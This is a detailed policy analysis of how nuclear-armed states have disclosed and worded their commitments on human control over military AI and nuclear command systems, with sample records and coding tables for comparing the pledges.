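Leaks and foreign estimates belong in a separate file from official disclosures. In a speech on 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for a new command for autonomous and robotic forces, and the speech counts as official disclosure. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memo of 30 November that Vincent's news site had obtained. The memo set a deadline of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and a date of 1 October 2027 for the command's initial operating capability. The memo's authors are officials, and there is no obvious reason to doubt it. But a negotiator who cited those dates would be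 relying on a news report, and the other side could decline to discuss them.

### The repositories and what they leave out

UNIDIR maintains the widest collection. Its *Policy portals* describes profiles of the AI policies of all 193 UN member states. The factsheet for its *Artificial Intelligence Policy Portal* adds that the profiles draw on official open sources and material volunteered by states, and that they link to the primary texts. Users can compare several states side by side and see where one has no material. France, Russia and the United Kingdom are among the funders, which makes it harder for any of the three to dismiss the portal as a rival's compilation.

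However, the portal covers all AI policy, so a country's profile can be full without containing any military documents. According to the factsheet, the profiles collect strategies, practices, responsible agencies and cooperation documents. The factsheet does not list testimony, budget lines or audit reports, where facts about nuclear command usually appear. UNIDIR advertises full-text document search for its older cyber portal but does not mention it for the AI portal.

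The best single source for statements by named governments is the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), a report by the Secretary-General. The General Assembly asked for states' views in resolution 79/239, its first on military AI, adopted on 24 December 2024. The UN wrote to governments on 12 February 2025 and printed the replies it had received by 11 April. The report reproduces replies from the European Union and 31 member states, about 16 per cent of the membership. It includes replies from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states (China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United Kingdom), but none from the United States or North Korea.

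A compiler needs to check the online library of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) before recording an American refusal on that basis. States had only two months to answer, and the library also holds submissions that arrived after the deadline, according to UNODA's page *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. Even a confirmed absence would show only that the United States had not answered this request, since it has published more on military AI than most of the states that replied.

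The resolution also limited its request for views to areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. The Secretary-General had gathered replies on those weapons for a separate report in 2024, so the two reports have to be read together. The 2025 report's summary is of little use for a baseline because it attributes nearly everything to "several States", including the concern about AI entering nuclear command, control and communications. Only the annexed replies show which governments wrote what, and the English edition gives some of them in translation because the originals came in five languages.

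Afina's survey for UNIDIR draws on consultations in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York, which reached many governments that never wrote to the Secretary-General. Delegates compared national strategies and good practices and spoke more freely than in a formal reply, but the survey mostly groups their views by region. It reports that states in West Asia and the Middle East expressed deep concern about AI and nuclear weapons at the meeting Pakistan co-hosted, and it mentions a lack of trust in South Asia. A reader may guess who was speaking, but a compiler cannot record that guess as Pakistani policy. The survey is more useful for finding out which governments have documents worth requesting.

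More statements will probably follow. SIPRI reports that the General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges on military AI in 2026, and delegations tend to bring written statements to such meetings.

### American rules on autonomous weapons and military AI

The central American text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The Congressional Research Service notes that international forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, so the directive defines one itself, as a system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

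Such a weapon generally needs approval twice. Before formal development begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. Before the forces may field it, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman must approve it. A weapon that has passed both reviews must repeat them if its algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment change enough to take it outside what the officials approved.

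The directive has wide exemptions from the senior review. They cover semi-autonomous weapons, some non-lethal systems, and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects such as missiles. The directive requires the department to document why a weapon falls under an exemption, so records should exist even where none are public.

A more important limit for nuclear command is that Directive 3000.09 does not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. Software that sorts satellite warnings or ranks options for a president is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, so the directive does not require the three officials to review it. The directive is therefore not proof that senior leaders review AI in American nuclear warning.

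*Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 analysis from CSIS, a Washington research centre, proposes to close part of this gap. It argues that the lethal decision now happens in the software that fuses sensor data, assigns targets and directs drones, and that the definition should cover this software. The argument fits the directive's wording well, since the directive classifies systems by what they do rather than what they are made of. But even the wider definition would exclude a model used to alert officers to incoming missiles, because it would cover only software that selects and engages targets.

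NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June 2026, until 3 September, to update the directive, and ordered a review every year after that. No new text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version is still the one to cite, with a note that a replacement is overdue. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, so part of American policy will stay out of the public record.

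The baseline should also include the memorandum's definitions. The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct them as needed. A human on the loop, who supervises the system but does not approve each action, would satisfy that definition.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) sent Hegseth six questions about the coming revision. He asked, among other things, how the revision would prevent friendly fire caused by decision-support software's targeting recommendations, and whether the Pentagon briefs allies on autonomous weapons that pass through their territory. The letter is evidence of a senator's concerns and not of executive policy, but a foreign delegation could ask several of the same questions.

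Congress has also legislated on AI, and drafts are easiest to confuse with laws in this category. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) covers an act already in force. The act requires the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials on advanced AI and to develop a standard way of assessing the models it uses. The legal research group LawAI considers these two provisions among the most notable.

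*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate committee draft of the fiscal 2027 bill that would turn the directive's review process into law, create a repository of AI failures and near misses, and bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The draft would also rely on the Pentagon's operational test office to check these systems, though the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The House Armed Services Committee wrote a less detailed version with a section on updating the policy, which Liang considers more deferential to the Pentagon. Both versions belong in the collection as drafts.

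Contracts with suppliers used to set some of the limits on American military AI. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and according to Liang, the Pentagon retaliated with unprecedented coercive measures. NSPM-11 then directed agencies to ensure that no company can block or alter a system the forces depend on. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) quotes former officials who had no doubt that the dispute had shaped the memorandum. A baseline built only from government documents would miss both the contractual limits and their removal.

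### What China, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and India have published

China publishes principles but very little about procedure. Its 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". A December 2021 position paper on regulating military uses of AI called on states, especially the major powers, not to seek absolute military advantage through AI and to keep weapons under human control. A November 2022 paper covered the ethics of AI in general, and the November 2025 arms control white paper treats AI, along with outer space and cyberspace, as a field that needs international rules. These documents set out how all states should behave but do not describe how the People's Liberation Army approves a system, and China has no public counterpart to the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09.

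The most precise Chinese text is a 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. It separates acceptable systems from unacceptable ones, and defines an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, operates without human intervention from start to finish, cannot be terminated, has indiscriminate effects, and can evolve by learning in ways its makers did not expect. Few militaries would want a weapon with all five features. A drone that picks its own targets but has an off switch would count as an autonomous weapon under the American directive, but would fall outside the category China wants to ban. Because the definitions differ this much, delegations that agreed to restrict "autonomous weapons" without comparing these texts would have agreed on very little.

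Compilers will also find Chinese military textbooks. *The Science of Military Strategy* is the best known in the West. Officers study these textbooks, and foreign analysts often quote them. They are useful evidence of military thinking, but they do not commit the government, so they need a separate label.

Russia's main text is the 2022 concept mentioned above, which describes in general terms how its armed forces should develop and use weapons with AI. Under the concept, people remain responsible. Russian diplomats have also said in Geneva that each state should choose its own forms of human control, and they oppose a new treaty on the subject. Like the Chinese papers, the concept sets out principles, but it is stronger evidence of doctrine because a defence ministry wrote it about its own forces.

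The United Kingdom comes closest to the American level of detail. Its Defence AI Strategy and accompanying policy paper, both published in June 2022, call for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, sets the working rules. It requires each part of the ministry to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI and refers the riskiest projects to top officials or ministers. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, cites version 1.1, dated 13 November 2024, and its standard of "appropriate human oversight". That appears to be the current version, though a compiler should confirm it with the ministry. Unlike the American Directive 3000.09, which covers weapons, JSP 936 covers AI, so it would apply to British warning or planning software that uses AI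 even if the software controls no weapon.

France published a military AI strategy in 2019. Its defence ethics committee issued an advisory opinion in 2021 that distinguishes fully autonomous lethal weapons, which France rejects, from weapons with some autonomous functions under a human commander, which it may develop. In 2024, France set up a ministerial agency for defence AI, whose existence is easier to document than its internal rules.

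India has published fewer documents. In October 2024 its defence ministry issued a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI, with criteria such as reliability, safety and transparency. The framework covers software testing and does not set out when a weapon may act by itself. The other text to collect is India's 2025 reply to the Secretary-General.

### What officials have said about AI in or near nuclear command

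Official facts about AI in nuclear command are scarce, and most of them come from papers written for another purpose.

The most concrete American statement on AI in warning came from General Glen VanHerck, who then led NORAD. In July 2021 he told reporters about experiments in which machine learning searched sensor data for changes, such as signs that a submarine was preparing to leave port. He said the software could give commanders days of notice and that people still made the decisions. The experiments concerned conventional forces, and he did not say that the software fed missile warning. Still, the same commander and some of the same staff would receive both the software's findings and missile warnings.

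Spending is easier to trace than software, but a budget total may not show how much goes to AI. In April 2025 the Congressional Budget Office projected that the United States would spend $79 billion over ten years on modernising nuclear command, communications and early warning. That total does not show how much, if any, will go to AI. Budgets are more informative where a programme has its own line. For example, CSIS reports that the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started in late 2025 with $225 million and that the request for fiscal 2027 was roughly $54 billion.

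The most specific public fact about computers in American nuclear command may come from a 2016 audit, in which the Government Accountability Office found that a system coordinating nuclear bombers and missiles ran on a 1970s IBM computer with eight-inch floppy disks. The Air Force replaced the disks in 2019. The audit was about the cost of old technology across the government, not nuclear risk.

Commanders' statements are broader. The 2025 testimony in which Strategic Command called AI central to modernisation carries weight because it was a prepared text for Congress. General Anthony Cotton, who led the command at the time, said in an October 2024 speech that AI would help leaders decide faster and with better information, but that people would still make the decisions. Neither text lists systems or functions, so a rival would learn little from them beyond the command's general direction.

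Nuclear and conventional command are also less separate than the documents' titles suggest. In February 2020 General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that nuclear command would operate partly through the network the Pentagon was building to connect all its forces. In March 2026, according to CSIS, the deputy defence secretary made Maven Smart System, which uses AI to assist intelligence and targeting, a formal programme and in effect the backbone of that network. The two statements are six years apart and do not show that Maven informs nuclear decisions, but a Chinese or Russian delegation could fairly ask whether it does, using official sources for most of its case.

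The record also has to show whether people held office when they made a statement. As head of the Pentagon's AI centre in 2019, Jack Shanahan said publicly that nuclear command was the one area where he hesitated about using AI. That remark counts as official disclosure, though of the lowest rank. His 2025 article on the subject counts as well-informed private opinion because he had left office by then.

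Russian officials have confirmed more about Perimeter, the semi-automatic launch system, than about any newer software. In December 2011 General Sergei Karakaev, commander of the Strategic Missile Forces, told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that Perimeter existed, was on combat duty, and could pass a launch command to missiles that other signals could not reach. Viktor Yesin, a retired general, said in 2018 that Russia had improved it. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, alluded to the system by its nickname, "Dead Hand", in an online quarrel with President Trump. Karakaev's interview is the strongest evidence of the three because he commanded the forces he was describing, while Yesin was no longer serving and Medvedev was making a threat. None of these remarks connects Perimeter with machine learning, so an entry that classified it as "AI" would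 go beyond what the officials said.

Russia's published nuclear doctrine, which President Putin revised in November 2024, includes among its conditions for using nuclear weapons reliable information about a mass launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that are crossing the Russian border. It does not explain what makes the information reliable or which programs process it. This is probably the most useful gap in the Russian record to note in a baseline on AI.

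Chinese white papers mention the same functions without linking them to AI. In the 2015 paper, for example, China promised to improve strategic early warning, command and control, and rapid reaction in its nuclear forces. In October 2019, Putin said that Russia was helping China build a missile attack warning system. The record should list this as an official Russian statement about a Chinese system.

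American assessments of China need the same treatment. The Pentagon's annual report to Congress on Chinese military power describes a posture it calls "early warning counterstrike", close to launch on warning, and tracks the satellites and radars that would support it. In a record of Chinese disclosure, the report counts as an outside estimate. It may well be accurate, but China can dispute it without retracting any statement of its own. More of this material is coming, most of it secret, because NSPM-11 directs American intelligence agencies to prioritize collecting information on foreign AI, including other countries' policies for governing it.

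In a 2022 policy paper, Britain promised human political control of nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which leaves open whether those systems use AI. France appears to have published nothing about software in its nuclear command beyond general assurances of human control.

### A sample record

Directive 3000.09 makes a good specimen because its status is unsettled and it has an earlier version to compare.

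| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| State | United States |
| Title | DoD Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* |
| Type and rank | Directive (2) |
| Issuing office | Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy |
| Approved by | Kathleen H. Hicks, Deputy Secretary of Defense |
| Effective date | 25 January 2023 |
| Language | English (original) |
| Release status | Public, on the department's Directives Division website |
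| Stored copy | Official text, saved May 2025 |
| Earlier version | 21 November 2012 |
| Known change of wording | "Shall" became "will"; an official called this unintentional (Human Rights Watch) |
| Status on 5 December 2026 | Latest public version; NSPM-11 required an update by 3 September 2026, and a search found none |
| Subject | Design, testing, approval and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |
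| Main standard | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" |
| Approval | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, before development and again before fielding |
| Exempt from senior review | Semi-autonomous weapons; supervised defence of bases, ships and vehicles against objects; some non-lethal systems |
| Outside its scope | Cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, and systems that are not weapons |
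| Bearing on NC3 | Indirect: warning and decision-support software is not a weapon system |
| Related texts | NSPM-11 (June 2026); Senate and House drafts of the fiscal 2027 defence act |
| Questions for the issuing state | Who decides what level of judgement is "appropriate"? Which rule governs AI in nuclear warning? Will the update be public? |
| Next check | On publication of the update, or after three months |

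## Comparing what nuclear-armed states have said about human control

Nuclear-armed states have published more comparable statements on human control than on any other aspect of nuclear AI. In January 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that key states affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's fact sheet *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects statements from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states. The association sees "a broad but loose consensus" in them and says the major nuclear states are not discussing how to put the principle into practice.

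The fact sheet is a convenient guide, but a compiler should quote the original texts, since both Russian quotations in the sheet are machine translations.

### The texts

In June 2022, Britain promised that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", however it used AI in its strategic systems, and urged other nuclear states to promise the same.

A few weeks later, France, the United Kingdom and the United States issued *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper for that year's NPT review conference. They undertook to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their sovereign decisions on nuclear use. Later documents copied this sentence more often than any other. The three governments called this long-standing policy and did not mention AI, so the pledge applies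 to any kind of automation. In a separate paragraph, they promised procedures that give leaders enough time to gather information and weigh their options in a crisis.

The Biden administration adapted the sentence for its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022. It changed "human control and involvement" to "a human 'in the loop'" and "sovereign decisions" to the president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use. The review's standing later became doubtful. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*, Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defense for policy, told senators in March 2026 that the Pentagon planned no new review. He considered the first Trump term's declaratory policy very good, and that term's review dates from 2018, four years before the pledge.

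The American report to the 2026 NPT conference removed most of the doubt. In it, the administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing the President's decisions to initiate or terminate" nuclear use. The Arms Control Association dates the report to May 2026 and says it preceded the conference, but the conference opened on 27 April. In a statement to delegates, the United States described the report as recently released. The record should use the date printed on the report.

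Congress wrote its own version into section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, stating that AI "should not compromise" the principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use requires "positive human actions". The association's quotation omits words from the middle of the provision, so a compiler should copy the text from the statute.

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House readout, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, told reporters the same day that the two countries had never made this statement before (Sullivan, 2024, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*). He also called the statement an agreement, which the readout does not.

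China's arms control white paper of November 2025 is less specific. It calls for human beings to take "the ultimate responsibility" and for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control, to prevent unauthorised actions. The passage does not name nuclear weapons, so the sentence from Lima is China's only pledge in the collection that does.

Russia published its first clear statement on human control of nuclear weapons in its national report to the 2026 NPT conference. *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a newsletter essay on the report, quotes Russia as ensuring "decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons". Russia calls this approach "an absolute constant" amid technological progress. It also notes that under Russian doctrine the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. The quoted passages do not address how this applies to Perimeter, a system under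 which launch authority could pass to junior officers. Moscow may regard an order given in advance as the president's decision.

France (2025) submitted its report for the same conference in March 2025, more than a year early. Only the French president can decide to use nuclear weapons or bring nuclear forces to operational status, and France says strict legal procedures support this control. According to the Arms Control Association, France also referred to the 2022 pledge in the report, under a heading on control over nuclear weapons and the decision to use them.

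India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". India had addressed military AI more generally in a submission to the UN four months earlier. The submission called human judgement and oversight essential, according to two Indian analysts in the Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026).

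Pakistan's statement is less direct. In its reply to the UN Secretary-General, Pakistan noted that some states had committed to "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions". It supported the principle and urged all "nuclear-weapon states" to endorse it. Under the NPT, that term covers only the P5, so on a strict reading Pakistan was asking five other governments to make a commitment it had not made itself. It has also endorsed an international document that repeats the 2022 formula.

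The Arms Control Association lists no statement by Israel or North Korea. The entry for each should read "none found" until someone has also searched official sources in Hebrew and Korean. Israel has a particular reason to stay silent, since a pledge about controlling nuclear weapons would end its policy of neither confirming nor denying that it has them. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces makes a pledge seem less likely. It provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system, but does not specify whether "automatic" means by machine or under standing orders.

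### Coding the wording

A compiler can compare these texts by asking which acts and weapons each one covers and how much legal or political weight it has. The acts are deciding, informing and executing. Deciding means choosing to use nuclear weapons. Informing covers everything that shapes that choice beforehand, such as warning, attack assessment and the preparation of options. Executing covers everything that turns the choice into a launch. The last column uses the earlier ranking of document types, from 1 for a statute to 7 for a speech.

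| Text | Deciding | Informing | Executing | Weapons | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK statement, June 2022 | Yes | No | Unclear | British nuclear weapons | Strategy (3) |
| US, UK and French working paper, July 2022 | Presumed | Yes | Yes | Nuclear weapons of all three | Joint statement (5) |
| US posture review, October 2022 | Presumed | Yes | Yes | American nuclear weapons | Strategy (3) |
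| Biden–Xi affirmation, November 2024 | Yes | No | No | Nuclear weapons | Readouts (6) |
| US defence act for 2025, section 1638 | Presumed | No | Yes | American nuclear weapons | Statute (1) |
| French NPT report, with the 2022 pledge it recalls | Yes | Yes | Yes | French nuclear weapons | National report (4) |
| Pakistani reply to the UN, 2025 | Yes | Unclear | No | Nuclear weapons | National report (4) |
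| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | "All relevant weapons systems" | Strategy (3) |
| Indian statement, February 2026 | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Nuclear weapons | Speech (7) |
| Russian NPT report, 2026 | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | "The field of nuclear weapons" | National report (4) |
| US NPT report, 2026 | Presumed | Yes | Yes | American nuclear weapons | National report (4) |

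The 2022 formula is marked "presumed" because, read literally, it requires human control over the actions that inform a decision and the actions that carry it out, but does not require a human to make the decision. The drafters evidently took that for granted, since only a person can make a "sovereign" or presidential decision. The Biden–Xi sentence covers only the decision itself, not the actions that inform it or carry it out.

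The American wording also changed between 2022 and 2026. In the posture review, the pledge covered "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The 2026 report dropped those words and added "in all cases". This could make the pledge broader, since officials no longer have to judge which actions are critical. It could also make it narrower, because one person somewhere in the process might now satisfy a promise that used to apply to every critical action. An editor may simply have been shortening a long sentence, but an American delegation should expect to be asked about the change.

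The phrase "in the loop" is also hard to interpret. The Arms Control Association takes its definition from the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, under which a human operator must select specific targets and authorise engaging them. That definition makes sense for a drone but does not specify what a human in the loop does when the task is to inform a president.

None of the texts in the table is a treaty, and only one, Section 1638, is a statute. It covers less than the American policy papers do. It states a policy, and the words "should not compromise" do not forbid any particular system. It is still harder to undo than the 2026 pledge, which appears only in a national report.

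Two people should do this coding separately and compare their results, because the cells they disagree about are likely to be the ones two governments would also disagree about.

### Three possible uses of AI

Suppose a government is considering three pieces of software. The first issues a launch order that no leader has decided on. The second identifies an apparent attack and reports it directly to the leadership without confirmation from an officer. The third ranks strike options and shows the list to a president, who picks one without a planner having reviewed the ranking.

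In the table below, a text "excludes" a use of software if that use would break the pledge on an ordinary reading. It "permits" a use that the pledge's limit clearly does not cover. It "leaves open" a use if reasonable officials could disagree about whether it breaks the pledge.

| Text | Issuing a launch order | Judging whether an attack is under way | Ranking strike options |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK statement, 2022 | Excludes | Permits | Permits |
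| US, UK and French working paper, 2022 | Excludes | Excludes | Leaves open |
| US posture review, 2022 | Excludes | Excludes | Leaves open |
| Biden–Xi affirmation, 2024 | Excludes | Permits | Permits |
| Section 1638 | Excludes | Permits | Permits |
| French NPT report | Excludes | Excludes | Leaves open |
| Pakistani reply, 2025 | Excludes | Leaves open | Leaves open |
| Chinese white paper, 2025 | Excludes, if nuclear forces are "relevant" | Leaves open | Leaves open |
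| Indian statement, 2026 | Excludes | Leaves open | Leaves open |
| Russian NPT report, 2026 | Excludes | Leaves open | Leaves open |
| US NPT report, 2026 | Excludes | Leaves open | Leaves open |

The first column is nearly uniform, which is why people can speak of a consensus. The entries would differ more if the example were changed slightly, so that the president decides to launch and software alone then composes the order and sends it to the missile crews. The 2022 formula and section 1638 exclude this because both require human action in executing a decision. The Biden–Xi sentence permits it because a human made the decision.

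The texts differ most over attack assessment. Under the 2022 formula, a finding that missiles are on their way is clearly critical to informing a decision, so relying on a machine's finding that no human had checked would break the pledge. The American report of 2026 is harder to apply. Washington could argue that the advisers on the emergency conference are the human in the loop even if no officer has checked the warning, while a critic could answer that "in all cases" rules this out. India's sentence refers to decisions "regarding" nuclear weapons, not just decisions to use them, so it might cover an order to raise the alert after a warning, and perhaps the warning itself.

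No text clearly excludes the ranking software. Even under the 2022 formula, officials would have to decide whether ranking is a "critical" action and whether a president who reads the list is exercising control over it. A president who chooses from five of forty possible options makes a real choice, but the software has already removed thirty-five options, more than the president rules out.

Each code applies to a single text, but some governments have signed several. Britain's own statement permits an attack assessment that no human has checked, but Britain also signed the 2022 working paper, which rules this out, so the stricter text describes its position. The United States is in a similar position if the 2022 pledges still stand. China has no stricter text. If an American delegation complained that Chinese warning software worked without human confirmation, China could reply that it had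 never promised to require such confirmation.

### Russia's objection and the trouble with translation

Russia accepts that humans should control weapons that use AI, but it rejects most of the terms other states use to describe that control. In its comments on the General Assembly's resolution about military AI, quoted by the Arms Control Association, Russia opposed including "meaningful human control" in international agreements. It also objected to "forms and degree of human involvement", to "context-appropriate human control and judgement", and to requirements such as predictability and explainability. It argued that international law does not clearly define any of these terms. The association dates the comments to December 2024, but that date is doubtful because the UN did not ask for replies until February 2025.

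Russia calls human control "an important constraint", holds the human decision-maker responsible for any use of force, and describes several ways a state can exercise control instead of offering a common standard. This is consistent with its diplomats' statements in Geneva about each state choosing its own forms of control.

Russia's objection to the word "meaningful" has some merit, because two governments could both truthfully claim "meaningful" control for very different arrangements. But Russia's own phrase, "decisive human involvement and judgment", is no better defined. If every state also chooses its own means of control and does not describe them, other states have nothing to compare. Negotiators could avoid the dispute over adjectives by specifying who must do what. For example, "an officer must confirm an attack warning before it reaches the president" is more specific than "meaningful"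 control and contains no term that Russia has objected to.

In its reply, Pakistan credited other states with a commitment to "meaningful" human control, but that disputed word appears in neither the 2022 working paper nor the Biden–Xi sentence. A compiler who relied on Pakistan's description would attribute to Washington a term it used in neither text.

Translation also creates unintended differences. In the Arms Control Association's machine translation, Russia's report to the NPT conference promises strict "oversight" by the country's highest leaders. In the version quoted by *Messages from Moscow*, the leaders exercise strict "control". The Russian word is probably *kontrol*, which can mean either directing something or checking on it. The UN's Russian edition of the French report, *Доклад, представленный Францией в контексте действий 5, 20 и 21 Заключительного документа* (2025), uses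 the word for both the president's political control of nuclear weapons and the verification of disarmament. The ambiguity matters because the difference between directing and checking is close to the difference between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. The entry should keep the Russian sentence and both English versions.

The readouts of the Lima meeting show a smaller discrepancy. *Advancing governance at the nexus of artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's English readout, in which the two leaders "stressed" the need for human control. The American readout uses "affirmed" instead. The rest of the sentence is identical in the two English versions, which suggests that officials negotiated it in advance. When a reporter told Sullivan that the two sides had obviously done so, he did not deny it. The different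 verbs probably mean little, though "affirmed" is slightly closer to a commitment.

The English text of China's white paper is also ambiguous. "Ultimate responsibility" could mean that a human takes the final action or that a human is held accountable, and a system that fires by itself could satisfy the second meaning. Readers would need to check the Chinese text to see which meaning it supports.

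### How the 2022 formula spread

Later drafters can copy a published phrase, as happened with the 2022 formula. In February 2023 the United States included it in a preliminary version of its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it hoped other states would endorse. The version launched internationally that November omitted the sentence. According to Su and colleagues, American consultations with allies had suggested that AI in nuclear forces needed "much more discussion". Shanahan points out that the final declaration does not refer to nuclear weapons. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but doing so did not commit them to a nuclear pledge.

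The phrase appeared again in the Blueprint for Action from the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in South Korea in September 2024. The Blueprint says it is crucial to maintain human control and involvement, then repeats the 2022 formula word for word, including "informing and executing". More than 60 countries endorsed it, including France, the United Kingdom and the United States, as well as Pakistan, which had no part in writing the original. China attended the summit but did not endorse the document, though it accepted the shorter sentence in Lima two months later.

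In December 2025, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), resolution 80/23, quoted both formulas one after the other in its preamble. The resolution credits the 2022 formula to France and the United Kingdom but omits the United States, which co-authored it, and ends the quotation at "sovereign decisions", before the words about nuclear weapons. It also places the Biden–Xi sentence "in the context of" military AI, although the American readout put nuclear weapons and military AI in separate sentences.

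The General Assembly went further than either formula in its own paragraphs, demanding human control and oversight over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that such systems will not start a decision on nuclear use by themselves. The resolution is not binding, despite the word "demands". France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it even though it quoted their pledges.

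The most recent attempt, at the 2026 NPT conference, failed. An early draft of the outcome document called for effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times. The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* reports that many states supported this, while several wanted the document to explicitly require human control over decisions on nuclear use. The second revision, which delegates were discussing on 18 May according to a United Nations (2026) transcript, still contained similar language. Elbahtimy found in *One Day To Go* that the third revision had replaced it with a general reference to discussing the risks and benefits of emerging technologies. ICAN France, the French branch of the campaign to abolish nuclear weapons, also complained in *TNP 2026* (2026) of weaker language on human control and AI, and attributed the document's general retreat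 to pressure from the nuclear states.

In *The Bomb Wins Again*, Rauf (2026) gives a narrower explanation, that Russia alone had opposed the passage on AI in nuclear command. If so, Russia objected to a shared text within weeks of publishing a similar promise of its own. The two positions are compatible, since a government can describe its own practice without wanting other states to define it. The delegates agreed on no final document (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*), so neither the old wording nor the new entered an NPT text.

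The spread of the phrase is therefore some evidence, though limited, that publishing such a formula is useful. Three of the states that repeated it in later documents had written it themselves, and governments tend to repeat their own wording. Pakistan's endorsement is stronger evidence, as is the decision of the resolution's drafters to quote existing pledges rather than reword them. The formula seems to have given willing governments a sentence they could reuse. China still did not accept "informing and executing", and the formula was dropped in 2023 over doubts among US allies.

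### Decision support and the case for a narrow sentence

Shanahan criticises these pledges mainly for addressing the easier danger, a machine authorising a launch, which governments can forbid in a single sentence. He worries more about false confidence in the information that leaders receive. An error in one model could pass through several connected systems before anyone notices. An intelligence analyst could also use a language model for work that seems unrelated to nuclear weapons, and its output could later enter a nuclear assessment without a label.

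An analyst who does this is a human helping to inform a decision, so the practice could satisfy even the 2022 formula. Shanahan proposes that American leaders require staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. This internal government rule would probably do more about the problem he describes than another public promise to keep a human in the loop.

Su and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a diplomatic perspective. They want governments to discuss how much human control they require, and to limit how far they automate nuclear and related systems and which kinds of AI they use to do so. They also see some restraint in the 2022 paper's promise of sufficient time for leaders. Faster warning software would help keep that promise by giving a president more minutes to think, but it could also encourage planners to expect an answer sooner.

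Sullivan defended the narrow approach when a reporter asked him to explain the Lima sentence. "You need to start somewhere," he said, with basic principles, and build from there. He did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI, but he saw a longer-term danger in two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to agree on almost anything in either field. He acknowledged that the incoming Trump administration had given no assurance that it would continue the work.

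Both arguments are sound, and they conflict less than they seem to, since Shanahan himself describes the Lima sentence as an important beginning. The critics are right about what the sentence covers, and Sullivan is right that China accepted it but had not accepted the longer formula. His argument depends on further steps, however, and in 2026 the Congressional Research Service found it unclear whether the two countries had taken any in line with the statement. If nothing is added for years, a government asked about its warning software can use the sentence as an excuse by pointing to the promise it has already made.

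American negotiators could ask their Chinese counterparts whether they would extend human control from the decision to use nuclear weapons to "executing" that decision, and then ask separately about "informing" it. China might accept the first and refuse the second. That answer would show that the disagreement is about warning and planning software, which no one can tell from China's decision not to endorse the whole REAIM document.

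## Choosing which categories of information to ask for first

A delegation could raise other subjects besides warning and planning software, but it cannot expect answers on all of them at once. Even the newest pledge leaves plenty to ask about. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 to keep humans in the loop on major military AI decisions, and that neither side has explained how this will work.

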